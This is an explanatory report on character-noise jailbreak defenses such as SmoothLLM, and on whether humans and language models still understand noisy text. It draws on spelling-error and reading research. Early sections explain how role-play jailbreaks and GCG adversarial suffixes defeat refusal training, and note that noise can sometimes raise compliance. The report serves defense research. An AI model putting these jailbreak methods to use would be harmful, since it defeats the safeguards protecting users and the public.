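# When Character-Level Noise Changes Meaning and When It Does Not, for Humans and Language Models

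## What do perturbation defenses assume about meaning?

Perturbation defenses protect large language models from misuse by randomly changing a prompt before the model processes it. The best known is SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's reply to each copy and takes a vote. These changes are character-level noise because they alter single letters or symbols regardless of what the text says. The method is useful only if an ordinary request still means the same to the model after the noise, a condition called the semantic-invariance assumption.

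Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are fluent prose, such as a role-play in which a fictional chemist with no rules explains his work. Others add an adversarial suffix to a plainly worded harmful request. The suffix is a machine-optimized string, usually gibberish, that serves only to defeat refusal. GCG, an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, finds such a string by repeatedly changing parts of it and keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. According to Robey and colleagues, finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries to the model.

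A language model works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than directly on letters. Software splits the text into these tokens before the model's own computation begins (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*). A common word may be a single token, while a misspelled version of it usually breaks into several. One wrong letter can therefore give the model a different sequence to work on. Robey and colleagues found that noisy copies of the same prompt differed in their number of tokens.

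Researchers check whether an attack worked with a judge, which is a rule or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any reply that contains none of them counts as a jailbreak. Other judges pass the reply to a second model, such as Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts whose replies the judge counts as jailbreaks.

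### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues took the idea from randomized smoothing, a technique for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. This weakens the influence of any pixels an attacker has altered. SmoothLLM adapts the technique to text in five steps.

1. It makes N copies of the prompt. The published experiments use between 2 and 20.
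2. In each copy it changes q percent of the characters, choosing new positions and new characters every time.
3. It sends each copy to the model and collects N replies.
4. A judge labels each reply. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the vote comes out as "jailbreak"; a tie counts as "not a jailbreak".
5. It picks at random one reply whose label agrees with the vote, and returns that reply to the user.

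When the vote is "jailbreak," SmoothLLM still gives the user one of the jailbroken replies. It does not generate refusals itself, so any refusal has to come from the model's safety training, which must work on a prompt full of stray characters.

The vote also compares only the judge's labels, not the content of the answers. Suppose ten copies of a harmless question yield nine sound answers and one answer to a misread question. All ten can carry the same label, in which case the user has a one in ten chance of getting the answer to the misread question. In the basic algorithm, the model never processes the clean prompt.

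There are three kinds of noise. New characters come from a fixed alphabet of 100 digits, upper- and lower-case letters, punctuation marks and other symbols. The question "What is a good name for a small grey cat?" has 41 characters, so at q = 10 percent each kind of noise involves four of them, rounding down.

| Noise | What happens | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A random character goes in after each of four randomly chosen characters | `Wh%at is a goKod name for a sm7all grey c,at?` |
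| Substitution | Random characters replace four randomly chosen characters | `Wh%t is a goKd name for a sm7ll grey c,t?` |
| Patch | Random characters replace a run of four consecutive characters | `What is a good x!R9 for a small grey cat?` |

Robey and colleagues use "swap" to mean substitution, not transposition (as in "probelm"), which SmoothLLM does not use. Insertion keeps every original letter in the text, while substitution and patch replace some of them. A patch replaces consecutive characters, so most words stay intact but one may be lost entirely.

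The defense adds noise to the entire prompt because it cannot detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The attack prompts that Robey and colleagues generated for Meta's Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10 percent, substitution picks 16 characters in each copy, and on average about seven of those are in the 72 characters of the request. The defense adds noise to harmless questions at the same rate.

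### Perturbation defenses in 2026

The SmoothLLM preprint dates from October 2023. The journal version (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) with a more modest abstract, which changes "the first algorithm" for mitigating jailbreaks to "an algorithm" and drops the state-of-the-art claim.

Researchers still treat the method as a standard point of comparison. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defenses into six stages, from training to filters on the finished reply, and places character noise in the input modification stage. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, count voting over altered copies among the standard safeguards and include it in a stack of seven, with four copies and 10 percent substitution. *EvoDefense* (2026) uses SmoothLLM as a baseline. PandaGuard's open-source toolkit includes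 an implementation, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, that defaults to three copies with 10 percent substitution.

There is less evidence of everyday use. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) lists perturb-and-vote among the families of input-side defense "in common use" and tests it on six publicly downloadable models, but names no product that runs it. A toolkit module and a series of academic baselines do not show that any large commercial service adds character noise to inputs before its model processes them.

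Newer designs keep the noise but change the steps around it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step that uses a spelling check, a paraphrase or a similar operation to turn each noisy copy back into normal text before the model answers. If the vote then favors answering, the user gets the model's reply to the original, unperturbed question. This design can tolerate more damage from the noise than SmoothLLM can, since a copy only has to stay intelligible enough to produce the right vote.

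*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) drops both the vote and the randomness at the moment of use. An evolutionary search finds one fixed rule for inserting punctuation before, after or around tokens, which is meant to keep words whole and was tested on 33 open models. The search scores each candidate rule on how well it suppresses jailbreaks and how little it lengthens the prompt, but not on whether harmless requests still work, because that would have required a second round of queries for every candidate. The design instead assumes that "benign queries keep their meaning under minor punctuation noise". This semantic-invariance assumption was checked only later, on 1,120 short questions, which showed only a small loss.

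### What noise can do to a request

Noise can leave the meaning of a request recoverable, destroy it, or change it. Most people can restore every word of "Wh%t is a goKd name for a sm7ll grey c,t?", so the meaning is recovered. In "What is a good x!R9 for a small grey cat?", the meaning is lost because the key word is unreadable and the context does not settle whether it was "name", "diet" or "toy". A single substitution can also produce "What is a good game for a small grey cat?" This is a real-word error, an edit that turns one word into another valid word, and it changes the meaning of the request.

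Random noise will seldom produce exactly that edit, but when it does, nothing in the sentence looks wrong, and the model gives a fluent answer to a question the user never asked. The vote offers no protection, because the judge checks replies for harm or refusal phrases, not for relevance to the original question. If the noise had only made the question unreadable, the model could have replied that it did not understand, and the user could have asked again.

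Noise that destroys a prompt's meaning can also distort measurements of a defense. Robey and colleagues use the term "incoherency threshold" for the noise level beyond which a model can no longer understand a prompt. In one of their examples, the original prompt was a request to Llama 2 for a website to help users cheat on exams. After substitution at q = 20 percent, the model replied that the words and symbols "do not form a valid question". This reply was harmless, but the judge counted it as a jailbreak because it contained none of the refusal phrases on the judge's list, which raised the measured attack success rate.

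All three outcomes describe what a text means to a human reader, which is separate from how a model responds to it. An adversarial suffix is meaningless to a person before and after the noise, yet changing a few of its characters can switch the model from complying to refusing. Noise also seems able to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. A role-play jailbreak keeps its meaning when some letters are wrong, but in tests by Pratap and colleagues, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, complied with 38 of 100 jailbreak prompts under SmoothLLM and only 24 when undefended. The evidence is modest (p ≈ 0.03, for one model out of six, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but it fits the idea that noise can change a model's behavior while leaving the message readable.

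Tests of the assumption are complicated because researchers have to infer from a model's replies what it took the prompt to mean. A bad reply may come from a misreading, or from a correct reading followed by a different choice about how to respond.

### Three claims in one assumption

The case for SmoothLLM needs three claims to be true together, and each can fail while the other two hold.

Perturbation defenses assume that a harmless request keeps its meaning under the noise. SmoothLLM returns a reply to a corrupted copy of the request, so the model must be able to recover all the names, numbers and negations as well as avoid refusing. The usual measure is nominal performance, a defended model's accuracy on harmless tasks. Lin and colleagues doubt that harmless requests survive the noise reliably. They argue that noisy prompts are unlike anything in the model's training, so the model may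 misinterpret them, and they describe SmoothLLM as prone to refusing harmless queries. Their claim about training is overstated, because text from the internet is full of misspellings, although a sentence containing "goKd", "sm7ll" and "c,t" is still much stranger than one with ordinary typing errors.

Perturbation defenses also assume that an attack will not survive the noise. Robey and colleagues base this claim on an experiment that altered only the attack's suffix and left the harmful request clean. Changing a small share of the suffix's characters often cut attack success by more than a factor of ten. Those suffixes were gibberish that a program had tuned piece by piece, and researchers disagree about whether fluent attacks are as fragile. Reš and colleagues count role-play framing among the precise cues that small disruptions can break. Pratap and colleagues hold that a few wrong characters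 do not change what a role-play scenario means. If they are right, the assumption that attacks break conflicts with the previous one, because noise mild enough to preserve the meaning of a fluent question will also preserve that of a fluent attack. One group put punctuation around words and the other substituted characters across the prompt, so neither result directly refutes the other.

Finally, the harmful request inside the attack has to stay recognizable enough for the model to refuse it. A model cannot assist with a request too garbled to read, but a less garbled one can be clear enough to answer and still no longer look like the clean text on which developers trained the refusals. Pratap and colleagues hypothesize that this explains Phi-4's extra failures. Reš and colleagues also report rare cases in which a model refused the original prompt but not the altered one.

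The formal analysis of SmoothLLM assumes this last claim. It gives a formula for the defense success probability, which is the chance over the random noise that the defended model does not return a jailbreak. The formula counts only changes to the suffix, as if noise in the request had no effect. It also requires the suffix to be k-unstable, meaning that the suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this condition "rarely holds in practice".

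Breaking a suffix calls for more noise, but more noise also makes requests harder to read, whether they are harmless or harmful. After seeing replies like the one about the exam website, Robey and colleagues advise that q should be "small enough such that the prompt retains its semantic content". But q measures a share of characters, and meaning is not spread evenly over characters. In the question about the cat, four substitutions can leave every word recoverable, while a single one can turn a request for a name into a request for a game.

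## When does a small edit change what a text says?

We can estimate with simple arithmetic how many words random noise leaves intact and how often a damaged word becomes another word. Whether the meaning changes depends on which characters the noise alters.

### How many words escape

If noise changes each character independently with probability q, the probability that a word of L letters stays unchanged is (1 − q)^L, so long words are more likely to be altered than short ones.

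| Letters in the word | q | Intact | One letter hit | Two or more hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 32% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 27% | 62% |

The formula closely approximates the result for SmoothLLM, which picks a fixed number of positions instead of deciding separately whether to change each character. In a prompt of 168 characters with 16 substitutions, a five-letter word is left unchanged 60 percent of the time.

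Insertion touches slightly more words than substitution, since a character inserted after the preceding space also becomes part of the word. At q = 10 percent, insertion leaves 53 percent of five-letter words and 31 percent of ten-letter words unchanged. A patch touches far fewer words. A 16-character patch can start at 153 places in the same prompt, and only 20 of those touch a given five-letter word in the middle of the prompt, so the word is untouched 87 percent of the time. But 12 of those 20 overwrite the word completely, whereas substitution at the same q changes all five letters only about once in 100,000 tries.

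The copies together contain much more information than any one of them. With ten copies at q = 10 percent, a ten-letter word is intact in at least one copy 98.6 percent of the time. Taking the most common character at each position across all ten could restore almost the whole prompt, but SmoothLLM never combines the copies this way.

### How often a damaged word becomes another word

Nine everyday words differ from "name" by one substituted letter: "came", "dame", "fame", "game", "lame", "same", "tame", "nape" and "nave". If a random lower-case letter replaces one of the four letters in "name", there are 4 × 26 = 104 equally likely outcomes, and these nine words make up 8.7 percent of them. Robey and colleagues instead draw the replacement from Python's standard set of 100 printable characters, which gives 400 outcomes and reduces the share to 2.3 percent.

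| Word | Everyday neighbors | Chance of another word, 26 letters | Chance of another word, 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 16 | 21% | 5.3% |
| name | 9 | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| medication | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A character edit is most likely to turn a word into another word when the word is short. "Medication" can become "dedication" or "meditation", but most words of that length have no neighbors. The counts depend on the dictionary, and a large one would add "kame" (a mound of glacial gravel) to the neighbors of "name". The counts also treat capitals as errors. For a reader who ignores case, "Game" and "naVe" are words too, which doubles the figures in the last column.

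The larger alphabet mostly produces visible damage. Of its 100 characters, 48 are digits, punctuation marks, spaces or line breaks, which seldom belong inside a word. A symbol inside a word shows the reader where the damage is, but not always what the original was. `nam%` is almost certainly "name", but `%ame` could be any of eight words, and both "name" and "game" would fit in the question about the cat.

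Ordinary typing errors can also leave the intended word unclear. Kernighan, Church and Gale, in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, took 14,742 words that a spelling checker had rejected in news agency text and looked for dictionary words one edit away. About 47 percent had exactly one candidate, 26 percent had several and 27 percent had none. "Acress" had six candidates, and the program preferred "acres" even though the sentence described someone "stellar and versatile", probably an actress. Human judges were very reluctant to choose between candidates without seeing a line or two of context.

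Punctuation and spaces, unlike letters, can also create a real word by cutting off the end of a longer one. "Please note the time" becomes "Please not, the time" if a comma replaces the "e" in "note".

A change goes unnoticed only if the new word fits the sentence. Of the nine neighbors of "name", only "game" makes sense in "What is a good name for a small grey cat?" "Cat" is more vulnerable, since "bat", "cap", "car", "cot", "hat", "mat" and "rat" would all fit. At q = 10 percent, about one copy in 150 contains one of these eight changes. With a 26-letter alphabet, it would be about one in 40.

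A real-word error also misleads readers only if the rest of the sentence looks sound. Robey and colleagues print a noisy copy of the request for an exam-cheating website, made by substituting characters at q = 20 percent. It begins `Dev:|Bp n websiteVthVt allows users No chert on`. "To" has become "No" and "cheat" has become "chert", a kind of rock. Both are real words, but so much else is broken that no reader would take the text as written. Lighter noise causes fewer real-word errors, but each one is harder to notice because the text around it is clean.

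### How often typing errors produce valid words

People who type or write by hand produce real-word errors much more often than SmoothLLM's noise does. Spelling checkers that look at one word at a time cannot catch these errors. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) gives the example of an employee whose role, "Manager", appears in a database as "Manger".

*Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992) reports that Peterson, in a classic 1986 calculation, worked out every possible single error in each word on a list of 350,000. About half a percent of the errors produced another word on the list.

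That figure weights a rare ten-letter word the same as "not". Short words are more common in real text and also turn into other words more easily. When Peterson weighted the words by frequency, the estimate rose to 2 percent for a small dictionary, 10 percent for one of 50,000 words and almost 16 percent for the full list.

The highest estimate counts many obscure words. For example, a large dictionary includes "wether", a castrated ram, and so accepts it where the writer meant "whether". Kukich also describes a test in which Damerau and Mays enlarged a word list from 50,000 to 60,000 entries and checked 22 million words of text. The larger list removed 1,348 false alarms and let only 23 more errors through, which suggests that rare words add little to the problem in practice.

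Counts of errors that people actually made are higher still. Kukich summarizes two collections of essays from the 1980s. Flor, Futagi and colleagues annotated essays that candidates typed in language and graduate admission tests (*Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, 2015). Pedler and Mitton collected errors by dyslexic writers (*A large list of confusion sets for spellchecking*, 2010).

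| Texts | Errors | Share that are real words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students' handwritten essays | 4,128 | 40% | Mitton, in Kukich |
| Essays by applicants to Cambridge colleges | 1,185 | At least 30% | Wing and Baddeley, in Kukich |
| Typed test essays | 26,412 | 18% | Flor and colleagues |
| Texts by dyslexic writers | 2,653 | 31% | Pedler and Mitton |

The 18 percent is probably too low, because the annotators were not asked to find every real-word error. The other shares are high partly because they include errors that aren't typos. Mitton's students mostly wrote the wrong small word ("he" for "her"), used the wrong ending or split a word in two ("my self"). People often replace one word with another, which random character noise does only by accident, so these rates are not valid estimates of SmoothLLM's.

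Some of the dyslexic writers' texts had probably already gone through a spelling checker, which removes non-words but sometimes adds new mistakes. Pedler and Mitton recall that an early version of Microsoft Word did not recognize "cooperation" and suggested "Cupertino", a city in California, so official documents contain phrases such as "agreement on bilateral Cupertino". The defense by Lin and colleagues, which can use a spelling check to repair noisy copies, could likewise replace an obvious misspelling with a wrong word that is harder to notice.

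### Where one character carries the meaning

English spelling is redundant. Most strings of letters are not words, so a random change to a word usually leaves an obvious error. Errors in numbers are harder to notice because almost any string of digits is a valid number.

Under substitution at q = 10 percent, a four-digit year stays intact 66 percent of the time, contains a letter or symbol that does not belong 31 percent of the time, and becomes a different number with no sign of damage 2.7 percent of the time. That last rate is about four times the rate at which "name" becomes another word. Even visible damage is worse in a number than in a word, because a reader cannot work out the missing digit in `19#5` from the remaining digits.

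Inserting a digit can make a number larger. Ten of the 100 characters are digits, and a zero after "15" turns 15 grams of salt into 150. The word "fifteen" has more characters that noise can change, but no single substitution turns it into another number. Some codes include a check digit to detect errors. In a book's ISBN, it is the last digit and is calculated from the others, so any single wrong digit makes the number invalid.

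Tests of typing errors often avoid this problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) add realistic keyboard errors to test questions for 18 open models. They leave numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, because changed values would distort the scores. This makes sense for measuring how well a model copes with misspellings. But SmoothLLM does not exempt numbers, so tests like this don't measure its effect on quantities.

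Noise can also reverse a negation or make it unreadable. The sentence "The shop is not open" becomes its opposite if a "w" replaces the "t", which happens in fewer than one copy in a thousand at q = 10 percent. The noise replaces that letter in about one copy in ten, usually with some other character, as in `The shop is no% open`, and the reader then has to guess between "not" and "now". Inserting a hyphen can also reverse a meaning. A football player who will "resign" is leaving, while one who will "re-sign" is staying.

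Other kinds of text are similarly exposed:

- **Units.** A single substitution turns 5 mm into 5 km. Changing only the case of a letter turns mW (milliwatts) into MW (megawatts), a factor of a billion.
- **Names.** "Marie" can become "Maria", and "Iran" can become "Iraq". With an unfamiliar surname, a reader may have no way to tell that anything is wrong.
- **Code.** In the Python expression `a + b`, ten of the 100 characters would replace the plus sign with another valid operator, such as minus or "greater than". The large alphabet offers little protection here, because its symbols are part of the language.
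- **Web addresses.** One different character gives a different address, which may lead nowhere or to someone else's site.

A request for a cat's name contains none of these, while a request to check an invoice or debug a program may contain dozens.

### Why edit distance does not measure meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Robey and colleagues define when a suffix is k-unstable using a simpler measure, Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Both measures weight every character equally, regardless of the text's meaning.

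| Change | Edit distance | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "grey" to "gray" | 1 | None |
| "not open" to "now open" | 1 | Reversed |
| "15 grams" to "150 grams" | 1 | Ten times as much |
| "problem" to "probelm" | 2 | Recoverable |
| "couch" to "sofa" | 4 | Almost none |

The edit distance between two texts does not determine whether they mean the same thing. This matters for robustness guarantees that cover every edit up to some distance, because they count "now open" as a harmless variant of "not open".

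Giving different edits different penalties helps to guess which word a writer intended, but the penalties do not measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. For example, the spelling checker that Pedler and Mitton used gives a smaller penalty for adding the missing "c" to "sissors" than to "satter", because people are more likely to leave it out of "scissors" than out of "scatter".

Researchers therefore also need human judgments. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares several automatic measures with people's ratings of altered sentences. It finds that simple attacks on machine translation systems do not generally preserve meaning when they are made without regard for it. An attack that changes a sentence's meaning proves little about the translation system, because the translation should change too.

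### How people judge altered text

People usually judge that changing a few characters leaves a text's meaning intact. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack that searches for the letter changes most likely to mislead a text classifier. In the paper's human evaluation, these changes rarely altered the meaning of a sentence. The paper argues that replacing whole words is much more likely to alter it.

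In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), each participant compared 30 altered texts with their originals and judged whether each altered version was understandable and still meant the same. On average, participants judged that 94 percent met both conditions. The sample covered every type of character change in the study and three types of word change that the researchers expected to be harmless.

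This result supports the semantic-invariance assumption less strongly than it appears to, because participants could see the original, which makes a damaged word much easier to recognize. The question also didn't distinguish texts that nobody could read from texts that clearly meant something else, so the remaining 6 percent could be either.

*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) is more critical of machine-made edits. It gives the example of "dumb" becoming "dub", a different word. The researchers instead collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. In their human studies, an attack that used these spellings preserved meaning over 50 percent better than TextBugger, an established method that generates its own edits. Unlike random noise, spellings that people alter on purpose are usually meant to be understood.

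Attacks that replace whole words preserve meaning much less well. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants rated such texts on a scale from 1 to 4. The altered texts scored 2.60 for clarity, against 3.44 for the originals, and 2.11 for keeping the original meaning. The averages for individual attacks ranged from 1.7 to 2.67. These scores show that a text can lose much of its meaning even when every word in it is valid, though they are not directly comparable with the 94 percent, which came from a yes-or-no question.

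All four human studies predate SmoothLLM, so none tested its mixture of letters, digits and symbols at 10 or 20 percent. In a better test, people would see only the noisy text and write down what they think the original was. Researchers would count confident wrong answers separately from blanks.

Confident mistakes matter because readers are less likely to suspect text that seems clear. In the 2023 study, participants labeled 86.8 percent of the least clear altered texts as the work of a computer, compared with 25.5 percent of the clearest ones.

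## How well do people read words with transposed letters?

People usually understand words with transposed letters, but they read them more slowly. Transposition distorts a word less than the substitutions SmoothLLM makes, because it keeps every letter. The experiments are still relevant to the semantic-invariance assumption, because they show how much distortion readers can correct when they have all the letters, and where they fail even then.

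### The "Cmabrigde" message

In September 2003, a scrambled message that began `Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy` spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in the right place, because people read "the wrod as a wlohe".

Matt Davis, who studies language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had heard of no such research there and wrote an account of what the message gets right and wrong. The idea goes back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, which he described in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*. He wrote that randomizing the middle letters of words had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' ability to understand a text, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page. Rawlinson's claim was about comprehension,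 but the message says that scrambled text is no trouble to read.

Davis took three sentences from BBC News and scrambled them by the message's own rule. They begin:

1. `A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont near the UN haduqertares in Bagahdd`
2. `Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes`
3. `A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet`

Davis found each of the three scrambled sentences harder to read than the one before and expected other people to agree. If only the first and last letters mattered, all three would be equally easy. One difference is that the scrambling in the first sentence kept letters in the correct half of each word, while in the third sentence "manslaughter" became `magltheuansr`, which moved the "n" from third place to tenth.

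The message itself is easy to read for several reasons. Its rule leaves words of two or three letters unchanged, including many of the grammatical words that show how a sentence is structured. In the sentence that ends `you can sitll raed it wouthit porbelm`, eight of the 15 words are intact. Many of the others have only neighboring letters swapped, and some still sound like the originals. For example, `toatl` sounds like "total", but `ttaol` would not. None of the scrambled words spells a different word, and the text is fairly predictable.

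The message breaks its own rule. `Rscheearch` has two c's and two h's, so it cannot be a scramble of "research" or "researcher", though few readers are likely to notice.

Davis and his colleague Dennis Norris, who builds computer models of reading, later made the opening harder to read. Their version, in the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, begins `Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery`. It keeps the first and last letters in place but moves the other letters further, changes how the words sound, and puts unrelated words such as "crag", "dim" and "tins" inside them.

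Some scrambled words can be unscrambled in more than one way. Davis reprints a sentence by Clive Tooth, `The sprehas had ponits and patles`, which could stand for "The sherpas had pitons and plates" or "The shapers had points and pleats". Without more context, no reader could tell which one the writer meant.

### What transpositions cost readers

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much transposed letters slow reading. They asked 30 students at the University of Durham to read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the altered sentences, two adjacent letters were swapped in every content word of five or more letters, about 40 percent of all words.

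| Transposition | Example | Words per minute | Drop in speed | Pauses of the eye per sentence | Average pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Internal letters | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| Final letters | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Initial letters | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

The manuscript gives the slowdown from internal transpositions as 12 percent, but a drop in reading speed from 255 to 227 words per minute is 11 percent, which is also the figure Davis cites. (The time spent per word does rise by 12 percent.) Readers also looked back more often, with backward movements rising from 15 percent of all eye movements in normal text to 21.5 percent when the initial letters were transposed.

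Rayner and colleagues consider these slowdowns underestimates, because most words in each sentence were normal. If the altered words caused the entire delay, an internal transposition added about 73 milliseconds to the reading time of a word, a final one 205 and an initial one 332. *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019) reports a similar direct measurement for internal transpositions. Its French participants spent 67 milliseconds longer on words with two inner consonants swapped.

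The Durham students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. People can evidently follow a sentence without identifying every word in it. That may be enough for a sentence about a boy who asks for help with a problem, but an instruction can depend on the one word the reader missed.

In 2008, White, Johnson and colleagues published fuller experiments that compared transpositions at the beginning and end of words, and of inner and outer letters. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) report in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* that outer transpositions disrupted reading more than inner ones, and that those at the very beginning disrupted it most. Transpositions were more disruptive in rare words than in common ones, though Man, Parker and Taylor (2024) note in *Flexible letter-position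 coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* that this difference appeared only in total reading time. Initial transpositions remained the most disruptive even when readers could not see the next word before their eyes reached it.

First and last letters seem to matter for different reasons. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, describe an experiment in which Johnson and Eisler filled the spaces between words with # signs. Final letters then lost their special importance, which suggests that they normally benefit from the empty space beside them. First letters remained especially important, perhaps because readers use them to narrow down the possible words.

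### How much do readers understand?

Warrington and colleagues adapted the sentences from the 2008 study and gave them to 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. In the altered text, they transposed two adjacent letters in every word of five letters or more. Participants answered 94 percent of the comprehension questions correctly on average, and accuracy did not differ significantly between normal and altered text.

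Afterwards, the participants went through the sentences on paper and circled any words they did not understand. Of the 40 participants, 31 circled no transposed words, and nobody circled more than two. On average they circled nine of the ten random letter strings that the researchers had mixed in, so they were not leaving everything unmarked. One of these strings, `eoynam`, is an anagram of "yeoman", so having all the right letters is not always enough for readers to recognize a word.

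This is a better result than in the Durham experiment, where half the students reported words they had not understood. The procedure may explain some of the difference. Warrington and colleagues told participants in advance that they would probably be able to guess most of the mixed-up words, and participants had read the sentences once before they started circling.

Neither check would reliably catch a confident misreading. Someone who mistakes one word for another has no reason to circle it, and a yes-or-no question exposes the mistake only if the answer depends on that word. The researchers also left out every transposition that would have produced a real word. So their results show that people can recover a word from a misspelling, but not that they would notice a transposition that spells another word.

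A second experiment, with 40 new participants, corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it. In the first experiment, transpositions at the start of a word had slowed older readers more than young ones, but this difference disappeared in the second. Older readers therefore seem to recognize the words at first sight much as young readers do, but to spend longer checking them afterwards.

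### How loosely do readers register letter order?

Experiments with single words show that people register which letters are present more reliably than their order. In a lexical decision task, participants press a button to indicate whether a string of letters is a word. They find `jugde` harder to reject than `judpe`, even though `jugde` differs from `judge` in two positions and `judpe` in only one.

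In masked priming, a string called the prime appears for about 50 milliseconds before the word that the participant has to respond to. A mask, such as a row of # signs, keeps the participant from noticing the prime. *The Overlap Model* (Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea, 2008) reports that people respond faster to "judge" after the prime `jugde` than after `jupte`. `Jugde` helps because it closely resembles "judge", which is also why it is hard to reject in lexical decision. It also speeds up the response to "court", so it seems to activate the meaning of "judge" and not just its spelling.

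Readers also tolerate transposed letters when reading whole sentences. Lee and colleagues tracked the eyes of 100 skilled adult readers. A word such as "monkey" first appeared as `monkey`, `mnokey` or `mrekey`, and changed to the correct spelling when the reader's eyes reached it. Readers then looked at the word for an average of 250 milliseconds after the correct preview, 257 after the transposed one and 290 after the one with wrong letters.

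Such results are better evidence about the first moments of word recognition than about how well people understand a text, and they can depend on the task. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (Adelman and Trifonova, 2026) compared `rejectcs`, which repeats a letter of "rejects", with `rejectas`, which adds a new one. The repeated letter led to faster responses in two of the three tasks, but not in masked priming with lexical decision.

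### Why is letter order so flexible?

Early computer models of word recognition gave each letter a fixed slot. `Jugde` and `junpe` each match "judge" in three slots out of five, so these models treated both as equally similar to it. The experiments contradict this, and researchers have proposed several models to replace the early ones.

The overlap model of Gomez and colleagues explains the flexibility by uncertainty about where each letter is. It works as follows:

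1. After a brief glimpse, each letter is spread over several positions in a bell curve, with its peak at the true position.
2. The width of the curve depends on the position. It is narrower for the first letter than for the inner ones, so readers are surer of where the first letter belongs.
3. To compare the glimpsed string with a possible match, the model finds how much of each letter's curve falls in the slot where the match has that letter. The sum of these amounts is the overlap.
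4. If the reader has to choose between the correct string, with overlap *o*₁, and a wrong one, with overlap *o*₂, the probability of a correct choice is *o*₁^a / (*o*₁^a + *o*₂^a). The exponent *a* is greater than 1, which magnifies small differences.

Suppose every curve has a standard deviation of one letter position. About 38 percent of a letter's curve then falls in its own slot and 24 percent in each neighboring slot. After a glimpse of "judge", the overlaps are:

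| Possible match | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| judge | 5 × 0.383 | 1.91 |
| jugde | 3 × 0.383 + 2 × 0.242 | 1.63 |
| junpe | 3 × 0.383 | 1.15 |

If *a* is 3, the model correctly chooses "judge" over `junpe` 82 percent of the time, but over `jugde` only 62 percent of the time. Gomez and colleagues tested their model by flashing strings to people for 60 milliseconds and asking which of two alternatives they had seen. Predictions from a simplified version with two adjustable parameters correlated at .91 with 104 experimental results. The model assumes the uncertainty disappears with enough viewing time, which is why people can also see that `jugde` is misspelled.

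Norris and Kinoshita (2012), in *Reading through a noisy channel*, instead describe word recognition as an inference from unreliable evidence. Kernighan and colleagues' spelling program used the same principle, but there the noise came from the typist. Here it comes from the early stages of the reader's own perception. The account has four steps:

1. The visual system passes on uncertain information about which letters are present and in what order.
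2. More evidence arrives over the next few hundred milliseconds.
3. The reader weighs each known word by how well it explains the evidence and by how likely it was in the first place. In symbols, P(word | evidence) is proportional to P(evidence | word) × P(word).
4. The reader settles on a word once the evidence favors it clearly enough.

Davis and Norris explain that a reader who has made out the letters of "read", but is not yet sure whether the order is `read` or `raed`, does not need to look any longer because only `read` is a word. Their unit's computer model restores the whole "Cmabrigde" message and can still classify `raed` as a nonword.

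The overlap model measures how similar any two strings look, while the noisy-channel account adds the reader's vocabulary and explains what the reader concludes. The two could work together. According to Gomez and colleagues, Norris and Kinoshita suggested in 2007 that an earlier version of their own model might be compatible with a first stage like the overlap model.

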